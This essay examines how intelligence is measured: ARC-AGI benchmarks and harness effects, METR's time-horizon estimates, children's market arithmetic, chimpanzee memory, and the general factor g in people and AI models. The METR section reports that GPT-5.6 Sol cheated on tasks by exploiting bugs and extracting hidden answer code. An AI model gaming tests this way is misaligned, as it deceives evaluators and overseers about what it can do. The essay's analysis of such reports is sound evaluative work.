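Every learner has to assume something about the world, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply. A machine without the assumptions people are born with would be at a disadvantage on human tasks, and a machine with extra built-in knowledge could do well without learning much. Measuring anyone's priors exactly is impractical, so Chollet recommends that a test list the knowledge it assumes, and that people use it to compare only systems that start with roughly that knowledge. He complains that IQ tests assume a great deal of knowledge without describing it.

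His list comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what infants understand without being taught. It has four parts:

- objects hold together, continue to exist and affect each other by contact;
- some objects are agents that pursue goals;
- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted;
- space has distances, directions, insides and outsides.

A test that relied only on these would contain no words, no arrows and no pictures of cats.

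An obvious objection is that such a test measures how closely a system resembles a human being. Legg and Hutter averaged over all computable environments partly to avoid this. Chollet replies that human intelligence is itself specialised, and compares it to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb mountains, but couldn't survive on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but bad at finding the longest. He concludes that a human frame of reference "is not only legitimate, it is necessary", because we have to measure intelligence over some scope, and the tasks that matter to people are the only scope we can currently study in a meaningful way.

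This is a good defence of choosing human tasks, but Chollet concedes most of the objection when he says he wants to measure "a specifically human-like form of intelligence". An octopus that learned very quickly in the sea might score zero on his test, but that wouldn't show it was stupid. He adds that we wouldn't perceive a system as intelligent if its abilities had no overlap with ours. That may be true, but it only describes our perception of the system.

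### A line that bounces

Chollet published the definition along with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then apply the same change to a new grid.

In one task, the solver has to continue a diagonal line until it hits a red obstacle and then make it bounce off. The solver must infer this rule from the examples alone, then draw the whole answer, choosing the size of the grid and the colour of every cell. It gets three attempts, and an answer with one wrong cell gets no credit. Chollet made every task different and kept 200 of them private, so that developers couldn't solve them first and write the answers into a program.

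Chollet hoped that a system matching people on ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called this highly speculative and admitted that nobody had tested whether ARC scores predict anything else. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the related criticism that the benchmark may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle.

The best entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version with the same format, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

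Scores like these don't show how efficiently a model learned. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) compared cost and performance and found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than 1,000. Some models had probably also practised for the tests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run them, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Google's Gemini 3 used ARC's own number codes for colours while reasoning about a puzzle, although the prompt hadn't mentioned ARC or the codes. A company could generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on them. Chollet's formula would count that training as a large amount of experience, but outsiders can't measure it.

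### Games without instructions

Chollet suggested in 2019 that a better test would be interactive. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls ARC-AGI-3 the first major change of format since then. The test consists of 135 small video games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Players can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. They are not told the rules or what counts as winning. The first level of each game is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned so far.

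In the original ARC, the solver has all the information from the start. In ARC-AGI-3, what the player sees depends on its actions, so it has to act to learn more. This is much closer to the exchange of actions and observations in the formal models of an agent and its environment.

ARC Prize scores each completed level as

(human moves / AI moves)².

If people need 10 moves and a model needs 20, the model gets 25% for that level, and if it needs 100 it gets 1%. The score limits the extra credit for beating people and gives later levels more weight. Only moves that affect the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them. The score therefore measures experience by the number of moves and ignores how much computation the model uses.

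ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. This doesn't show that a typical person could finish them all.

### One model, two scores

When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%. On 3 September, the day OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Both were on the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that ARC Prize uses to test companies' models. The scores differed because the model was run with different harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages the model's memory, tools and attempts.

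ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It supplies all the information needed to solve each game, and the model writes its own notes to carry forward from move to move. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the record gets long, this harness replaces older material with a summary (compaction).

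ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it answers.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
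| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The two headline scores come from different settings, but the gap is almost as large when Astra uses maximum reasoning effort with both harnesses. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The Provider Adapter was also cheaper at every setting. When Astra solved the same game at the same setting with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens (the chunks of text that models process) with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.66 times faster.

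With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected machines to need to explore much more than people, even in games the machines solved.

OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are predictable, have fixed goals and are far simpler than the real world. In late October, EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two scores.

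A widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on that harness and Sol's 7.8%. But the headline overstates the harness's effect. When OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of help with memory, it scored only 38.3%, even on an easier set of games, so the harness can't account for all of Astra's lead.

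### Where the agent ends

ARC Prize's original policy was to use no harness for official scores, because it wanted to measure the model's own intelligence and a harness can contain its designers' knowledge. Researchers had built harnesses with a few of the public games in mind, and ARC Prize then tried them on others. With one from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

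OpenAI objected to the official setup in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026). The setup threw away Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, as it does in its own products, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI concluded that tests rarely measure a model by itself, and recommended testing models with the settings people use in practice.

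That 38.3% doesn't show whether the model was better than Claude Opus 5, which had just set the official record of 30.2%. The 38.3% came from the public games, which ARC Prize never uses for official scores because they are easier.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet partly relaxed his position. He still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark, but accepted general settings available to every customer. He admitted that letting each company use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable as long as testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both a Standard harness and a Provider Adapter. It says the first shows how models compare under the same minimal conditions, and the second shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it.

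The harness can be counted as part of the agent or as part of its environment. The games were identical in both tests. If the agent is whatever plays the games, the harness is part of it, and ARC Prize tested two agents in the same environments. If the agent is only the trained model, the harness is part of its environment, because it controls how much of the past reaches the model. In that case, one agent got different scores in different environments. In effect, the agent is the product for OpenAI and the model for tests that use the Standard harness.

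OpenAI's boundary seems more natural for memory. The human players had no notepad, but they could remember what they had just been thinking. With the Standard harness, Astra had a notepad but lost its private reasoning. If experimenters could wipe people's train of thought after every move, we wouldn't blame the players' intelligence for the result. ARC Prize replies that a truly general intelligence should cope by taking good notes. That is reasonable, but taking good notes is a different ability from the one the human players showed.

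A harness that contains strategies for the games adds knowledge of the task, which Chollet would count as priors. Tools are harder to classify. In a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, since the human players had no similar tools.

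The choice of harness also does not settle how much a model had practised. The Decoder notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, so the company could have trained it on similar puzzles, though there is no proof of this. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and did worse on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Astra came out later still, so the same doubt applies to it.

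### What counts as success

A score also depends on the rule for awarding points. At the March launch, ARC Prize compared models with the second-best of ten human players. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37% and Opus 4.6 came third with 0.25%. By April, ARC Prize had started comparing models with a player nearer the middle and had changed the limit on extra credit. *ARC-AGI-3* listed Opus 4.6 first with 0.50% and Gemini second with 0.40%. The new rule may not explain the whole change. The order hardly matters when scores are this low, but the same revision could matter a great deal among models that can play the games.

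The effect was much larger when METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do a software task that the model completes half the time. METR found that Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using methods that the task didn't allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

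| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which helps explain why the interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. The estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR judged from Sol's other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

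All three estimates are for the same model and use the same attempts. In Legg and Hutter's terms, though, the rewards come from the environment, so changing the scoring rule changes the environment, even if everything the model sees and does stays the same. Suppose another model had a time horizon of 20 hours and never cheated. By METR's central estimates, it would rank above Sol if cheating counted as failure and below Sol under either of the other rules.

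Which rule to use depends on what the score is for. A company that needs working software should count cheating as failure, whereas someone studying how well a model gets around restrictions might count the same behaviour as success. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a full description of the test would have to include them too.

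## Street arithmetic, a chimpanzee's memory and the general factor

People's scores on the same problem can also change a great deal when only the setting changes. Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985), in *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, found this with children who sold fruit in Recife, in north-eastern Brazil.

### Arithmetic at a market stall

The five children, four boys and a girl aged 9 to 15, worked on street corners or at markets. An interviewer posed as a customer, asked what various purchases would cost and how much change was due, and had the children explain their answers. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a school-style pencil-and-paper test. The test used problems the child had already solved at the stall, some as bare sums and some as short stories about people buying things.

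| | Questions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Selling at the stall | 63 | 98.2% |
| Word problems | 61 | 73.7% |
| Bare sums | 38 | 36.8% |

The reported statistics imply that even the child who did worst at the stall scored higher there than any of the five did on sums given without any context. The gap between the stall and the word problems could have been due to chance. The interviewers had altered some of the problems for the written test, for example by turning 500 − 385 into 385 + 115. The children did slightly better on the altered problems, so the changes don't explain the drop.

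The children used different methods in the two settings. One 12-year-old sold coconuts for 35 cruzeiros each. When a customer wanted ten, the child started from 105 for three and counted up to 210 for six, 315 for nine and 350 for ten. Brazilian schools taught the quicker method of putting a zero after the 35. On paper, the same child got 200 for 35 × 4 by adding the carried 2 to the 3 before multiplying instead of after. At the stall, the child had correctly charged 140 for four coconuts.

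Having real coconuts there can't have helped the children much, since you can't see from three coconuts that they cost 105 cruzeiros. Carraher and colleagues think the children reasoned about amounts at the stall, but on paper followed rules for moving symbols around without checking whether the answer made sense. The researchers don't want schools to give up written methods, because repeated addition becomes too slow with large numbers.

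Five children is a small sample, but a much larger study in India got a similar result. In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Undercover customers bought odd quantities, such as 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15, and paid with a 200-rupee note. In the first two studies, at least 95% of the children got each transaction right by their second try, mostly in their heads. But only 32% of the children in Kolkata and 15% of those in Delhi could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test.

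Banerjee and colleagues also tested 471 schoolchildren who had no experience of selling. The third study, in Delhi, gave these results.

| | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the right change (real market or pretend one) | 85% | 10% |
| Story about buying two vegetables, first attempt | 36% | 1% |
| Subtraction and division without a story | 45% | 59% |

The ranking claim holds here, because which group is better at arithmetic depends on the kind of arithmetic. The pretend market was probably strange to the schoolchildren, but the working children also did far better on the story problem, and the schoolchildren were used to word problems. Offering rewards for correct answers made no detectable difference to either group. Encouraging the working children made them less stressed but no more accurate.

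The two groups differed in other ways, since families choose whether to send a child to work. In the second study, the schoolchildren were on average a grade ahead. Even so, schooling seems to have helped with abstract problems but not with the story about vegetables. Working children who still went to school did almost twice as well on the abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the story. MIT News quotes Banerjee as saying that this failure to carry over was "always the revelation" for him.

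This is strong evidence about skill but weaker evidence about intelligence, because each group was good at what it had practised. The percentages also compare groups, whereas the general factor depends on correlations between individuals' scores on different kinds of problem. Within each group, the children who were best at one kind might still have been best at the other.

### Ayumu's memory for numbers

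The best-known case of an animal beating people at a mental test comes from Kyoto University. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three chimpanzee mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In a harder version, five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the player had to touch the squares in the right order. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

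Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee, did about equally well whether the numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds. The shortest time barely allows a single eye movement. Nine university students did worse as the time got shorter, and Ayumu clearly beat them at 430 and 210 milliseconds. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults.

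However, Ayumu had practised far more than the students. He had spent a long time on an earlier version of the task, in which the other numerals disappeared when he touched the first one. The two chimpanzees then had ten test sessions of 50 trials each, while each student had one session. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) put Ayumu's accuracy at the shortest display time at about 79% and found that two people matched it after practice. *Do young chimpanzees have extraordinary working memory?* (Cook and Wilson, 2010) reported that two students "substantially outperformed" him after enough practice.

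New Hampshire Public Radio (2014) describes an unimpressed Matsuzawa holding up a journal reporting that practised humans were as good as chimpanzees at his test, and saying, "Really, I cannot believe this." It also asks why scientists would bother to train themselves to beat a chimpanzee. But the chimpanzee had trained too, so training the people makes the comparison fairer. The original claim still spread widely. In *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Collins corrects his 2012 post "Chimps 1, Humans 0", which he wrote before he knew about the difference in practice.

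Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans* reports Matsuzawa's suggestion that chimpanzees might be so good at this because a chimpanzee arriving at a huge fig tree has to see at a glance where the ripe fruit is and where the high-ranking males are sitting. He also speculated that our ancestors gave up some of this memory in exchange for language. If a few people can match Ayumu with practice, the difference that such an exchange would explain is smaller.

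The later studies don't prove that people are better than chimpanzees at this task either. Each had two volunteers, who had known the order of the numerals since childhood, whereas Ayumu began learning it at four. Inoue and Matsuzawa had also picked Ayumu because he was the best of the three young chimpanzees. His mother Ai, the best of the mothers, scored below the students' average. In Chollet's terms, the players differed in both priors and experience, and nobody has worked out who learned more per hour of practice.

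### Moravec's paradox

People also misjudge how hard mental tasks are. Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox.

His explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, so we do these things without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is so recent that we are still bad at it, and it feels hard. Long division therefore seems harder to us than walking across a crowded room because of how we evolved, while an engineer building a robot may find the walking harder to achieve.

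If he was right, people give too much weight to skills that humans developed recently when they list the tasks that need intelligence. A chess player looks cleverer than a waiter carrying four plates through a crowded restaurant, though for decades machines could replace only the chess player.

By 2026 the paradox no longer fits perception very well, since ordinary phones recognise faces and write down speech, which were extremely hard tasks for computers in 1988. It fits the skilled handling of objects better. In 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its π0.5 model could control a robot cleaning kitchens and bedrooms in homes it hadn't been trained in, but the robot still made mistakes that few adults would make. Meanwhile, with the right harness, GPT-6 Astra could usually beat the median human player at ARC-AGI-3's abstract games.

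The remaining gap may be due more to a shortage of data than to evolution. Programs that learn from examples do best where examples are plentiful, and the internet contains a vast amount of text but very little about how hard to squeeze a wet glass. If robots collect enough of this data, handling objects could become easy for machines, even though our evolutionary history would be the same.

Selective attention also makes the paradox look more regular than it is. People remember the tasks that are easy for humans and hard for computers, or the reverse. Nobody is surprised that both can tell a light room from a dark one, or that neither can predict the weather a year from now, so people overlook these cases.

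### The general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. The English psychologist Charles Spearman reported this in 1904, and researchers have found it repeatedly since. A person's rank therefore depends much less on the choice of mental test than the evidence so far might suggest.

A correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight-line relationship. It is 1 if they rise together in a perfect straight line, 0 if they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 if one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. Here is a made-up example with four tests.

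| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

All the correlations are positive. If we split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other, we get the same answer whichever way we split them: 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 are all 0.168. Spearman noticed that this should happen if the tests have just one thing in common, which he called the general factor, or g.

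Each test's correlation with the factor is its loading. In this example, the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that is associated with the factor. This share averages 43.5% across the four tests, so more than half of the variation comes from abilities specific to each test, luck and other causes. Real data don't fit this pattern as neatly, and psychologists usually need some narrower factors as well, such as verbal or spatial ability.

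Spearman held that it hardly matters which tests we use to measure g, as long as there are enough of them and they are varied, because each test's peculiarities tend to cancel out. He called this the "indifference of the indicator", and it bears directly on the ranking claim.

We can calculate how well this works. Suppose that every test correlates at 0.4 with every other, and that we give people two sets of tests with no test in common. If each set has k tests, the correlation between people's totals is

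0.4k / (1 + 0.4(k − 1)).

If the totals follow a bell curve, we can also calculate how often two randomly chosen people would rank in the same order on both sets.

| Tests in each set | Correlation between totals | Chance of the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 63% |
| 2 | 0.57 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.87 | 84% |
| 20 | 0.93 | 88% |

With one test in each set, the order of two people depends heavily on the choice of test and is not much more reliable than a coin toss. With twenty tests in each, the two sets disagree about roughly one pair in eight, mostly pairs with similar totals. The ranking claim is still true of those pairs, but it matters much less than it did for the children in Delhi.

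Real test batteries agree even more closely when researchers compare their general factors, which leaves out luck and the peculiarities of individual tests. In *Just one g* (2004), Wendy Johnson, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues gave 436 adults three batteries that different psychologists had designed with different theories in mind. The general factors correlated at 0.99 or higher.

That doesn't prove that g is a single thing in the brain. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern of correlations could arise if each test used a random selection from a large number of small, unrelated abilities. Any two tests would share some abilities, so their scores would correlate. The general factor may therefore be a useful summary of test scores without being their cause, and it would predict how someone will do on the next test about as well either way.

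### Thirty-one countries and a Kenyan village

Most of the early research on g involved people in Europe and North America, where schools teach similar things. For *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations* (2019), Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham collected 97 existing sets of test results, covering 52,340 people in 31 non-Western, non-industrialised countries, and analysed them all in the same way.

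A single factor emerged in 71 of the 97 samples. In 23 of the other 26, several factors emerged, but they were correlated and produced one general factor above them. The first factor accounted for an average of 45.9% of the differences in scores, similar to the figure for Western samples. Warne and Burningham concluded that g is probably universal in humans.

This result is impressive because positive correlations should have disappeared in many of these samples if they were just a side effect of Western culture. But the samples could only show correlations among the abilities researchers tested. Psychologists often measure vocabulary, memory and puzzle solving, and seldom bargaining or knowledge of local plants.

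In *The Relationship Between Academic and Practical Intelligence* (2001), Robert Sternberg and colleagues tested 85 children aged 12 to 15 in a village in western Kenya on their knowledge of the herbal medicines used there against common illnesses. The children also took tests of academic intelligence and school achievement. Those who knew more about the medicines did no better on the academic tests, and did significantly worse on some of them. This was still true after the researchers allowed for differences in the families' social and economic position.

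They suggested that families had different plans for their children. Parents who expected a child to stay in the village might see little point in much schooling, so the child would spend the time learning practical things. Other children would concentrate on school and learn less about plants.

A negative result from one village doesn't outweigh 94 samples with a general factor. With only 85 children, a correlation between about −0.2 and 0.2 could easily arise by chance, so the weaker correlations mean little. A defender of g could also say that Sternberg and colleagues tested knowledge, which depends on what a child has had the chance to learn. If every child had spent the same time on plants and on schoolwork, the quicker learners might have done better on both.

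That is a reasonable defence, but it applies to vocabulary and arithmetic tests too, since nobody is born knowing words. Scores on these tests may correlate positively partly because schools teach both subjects to the same children. The correlation can shrink or become negative where learning one thing takes time away from another, as it may have in Kenya and does for children who work in a market instead of going to school. So even the general factor is partly relative to an environment, though it seems to appear in most of the environments where people have looked.

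### A general factor in AI models

The same calculations work for any group of test-takers, including AI models. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They found positive correlations between the tests and a strong general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, though each increase in size helped less than the last.

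In 2025, Greg Burnham of the research organisation Epoch AI published a similar analysis of newer models, titled *Benchmark scores = general capability + Claudiness*. The largest pattern was that some models were better than others at nearly everything. The next largest, "Claudiness", distinguished models that were unusually good at long computer tasks for their overall level, but weaker at advanced mathematics and at interpreting images. Anthropic's Claude models showed this pattern most strongly. Two models with the same general capability could therefore swap places in a ranking if someone replaced a set of programming tasks with a set of mathematics problems.

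Another approach starts by assuming a single ability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Anson Ho and colleagues gave each model one number for capability and each benchmark two numbers, one for difficulty and one for how sharply scores rise with capability. If that last number is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit above it should score 73%. This allows comparisons between models that have never been run on the same benchmark, as long as other models' results link the benchmarks. But the method would give every model a single number even if the models had quite different strengths, so the number itself is not evidence for a general factor.

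A general factor also means something different in AI models than in people, because the two populations are so different. Suppose there are two old models and two new ones.

| | Programming | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Old model A | 20 | 30 |
| Old model B | 30 | 20 |
| New model C | 70 | 80 |
| New model D | 80 | 70 |

Across all four models, the correlation between programming and mathematics is 0.92. But within each generation it is −1, because the model that is better at programming is always worse at mathematics. The general factor doesn't help someone choose between C and D, since both have the same average. Similarly, in a group of children aged 5 to 15, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, but studies of AI models often mix generations and sizes.

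AI models are also less independent of each other than people are. Many public models are modified versions of a few originals, and rival companies train on much of the same text. Companies know which benchmarks customers look at, so one with more money may improve on all of them at once. A factor that reflects training budget can still predict scores very well, but it might not predict them on a new kind of test that nobody has prepared for.

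A general factor is always specific to a population and a set of tests. If we tested only the ten best mathematicians in a country, their mathematical ability would vary so little that it would correlate only weakly with everything else. If we added twenty vocabulary tests to a varied set of tests, the factor would shift towards vocabulary. Spearman's claim is about varied sets of tests, and someone has to decide what counts as varied.

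### Intelligence in an agent and its context

Some philosophers would say that all of these studies measure the wrong thing. Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence belongs to "agents-in-contexts", never to an agent alone, and that a context can include the surroundings, other people, language and tools.

They define intelligence as the disposition to perform tasks successfully, where a disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way in certain circumstances. They then ask what has this disposition. A battery, a wire and a socket together will light any working bulb screwed into the socket. None of the three could do so alone, so the disposition to light bulbs belongs to the whole circuit.

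Barack and Jaegle then apply the same reasoning to three men with Alzheimer's disease. Otto is trying to walk to a museum in Manhattan. He gets there eventually, because the streets form a grid and even random turns will take him there. Notto has a notebook of directions and gets there much faster. Wotto has lost his phone in the woods and can't find his way back to his car. The men's brains are equally impaired, and the differences in how they do come from the notebook and the streets. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the system that finds its way to the museum is Otto-in-Manhattan, not Otto.

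They raise a serious objection to their own view. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. Similarly, the streets might just be something Otto needs, and not part of what is intelligent. They answer that anything the agent needs for every type of task, such as oxygen to breathe, is outside the intelligent system, and that more specific aids are inside it.

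This rule has the odd result that the more useful Notto's notebook is, the weaker the case for counting it as part of the intelligent system. It counts if he uses it only for directions, but if he finds it so helpful that he starts to rely on it for cooking, tennis and everything else, it becomes like oxygen and no longer counts. Barack and Jaegle say that their conditions won't settle every case, but this one is close to their own central example.

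A simpler account is that Otto has a disposition to find his way in places with a grid of streets. He would still have it in the woods, just as the wine glass is still fragile in its box. This is the weaker form of the existence claim, and it accounts for all three men without making Manhattan part of anyone's intelligence. Barack and Jaegle say they would be content with a view on which the agent simply is what they call the agent-in-context, so the disagreement may be partly about where to draw the agent's boundary.

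Their more important claim is that intelligence is "incommensurable", meaning that we can't put different agents in different contexts on one scale. They imagine Fred, a master toolmaker of the Stone Age, and George, who pushes buttons in a factory in the year 3000. Fred has spent years perfecting his axes and has invented new techniques. George is often inattentive, but his factory turns out far better tools than Fred's. George would also score higher on a modern intelligence test, though Fred would do better at most of what mattered in the Stone Age.

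Barack and Jaegle doubt we can know that Fred would do better than George if both had grown up in George's world. Fred's success depended partly on belonging to the right family, obeying his teachers for years and having very precise control of his hands. Some of that might be useless or even a disadvantage in a city run by robots.

They apply the same reasoning to g. They argue that there is no such thing as a "general task", so nobody can have a disposition to perform tasks in general. In their view, g only measures how well people do on tests in classroom-like settings, and it is never necessarily related to success in other contexts.

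That is true, but a relationship doesn't have to be necessary to be useful. If performance were different in every context, scores on different mental tests would be almost unrelated, but the scores in Warne and Burningham's samples are plainly related. The general factor, g, summarises how scores on many particular tasks go together. It doesn't require a general task, much as a cost-of-living index can summarise many prices without there being a general product.

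The correlations are weaker outside the classroom, and Barack and Jaegle cite research that finds little predictive power there. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) reviewed studies of job performance and estimated that its correlation with cognitive ability tests is 0.31, well below the 0.51 that psychologists had quoted for years. On the same assumptions as before, this means that the higher scorer of two randomly chosen workers would also be the better worker about 60% of the time. This counts against both complete incommensurability and the view that a test score settles who is more capable.

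Barack and Jaegle leave room for a compromise. They distinguish changes that create a new context from changes that don't, because they don't want to treat Otto in the morning and Otto in the evening as two systems that nobody can compare. They decline to say which changes create a new context, although that determines how much is incommensurable.

Correlations between test results could help to decide when a comparison of intelligence needs to state its context. People rank in nearly the same order on one large, varied set of mental tests as on another, so there is little reason to treat the two sets as different contexts. Moving from a market stall to a written test reversed the order of two groups of children in Delhi, so a comparison of those groups should state the setting. Correlations among people apply only to people, which leaves some comparisons unresolved. Nobody has given a varied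 set of tests to a large group that includes both students and chimpanzees, and the general factor that ranks the students can't be used to rank the chimpanzee Ayumu.
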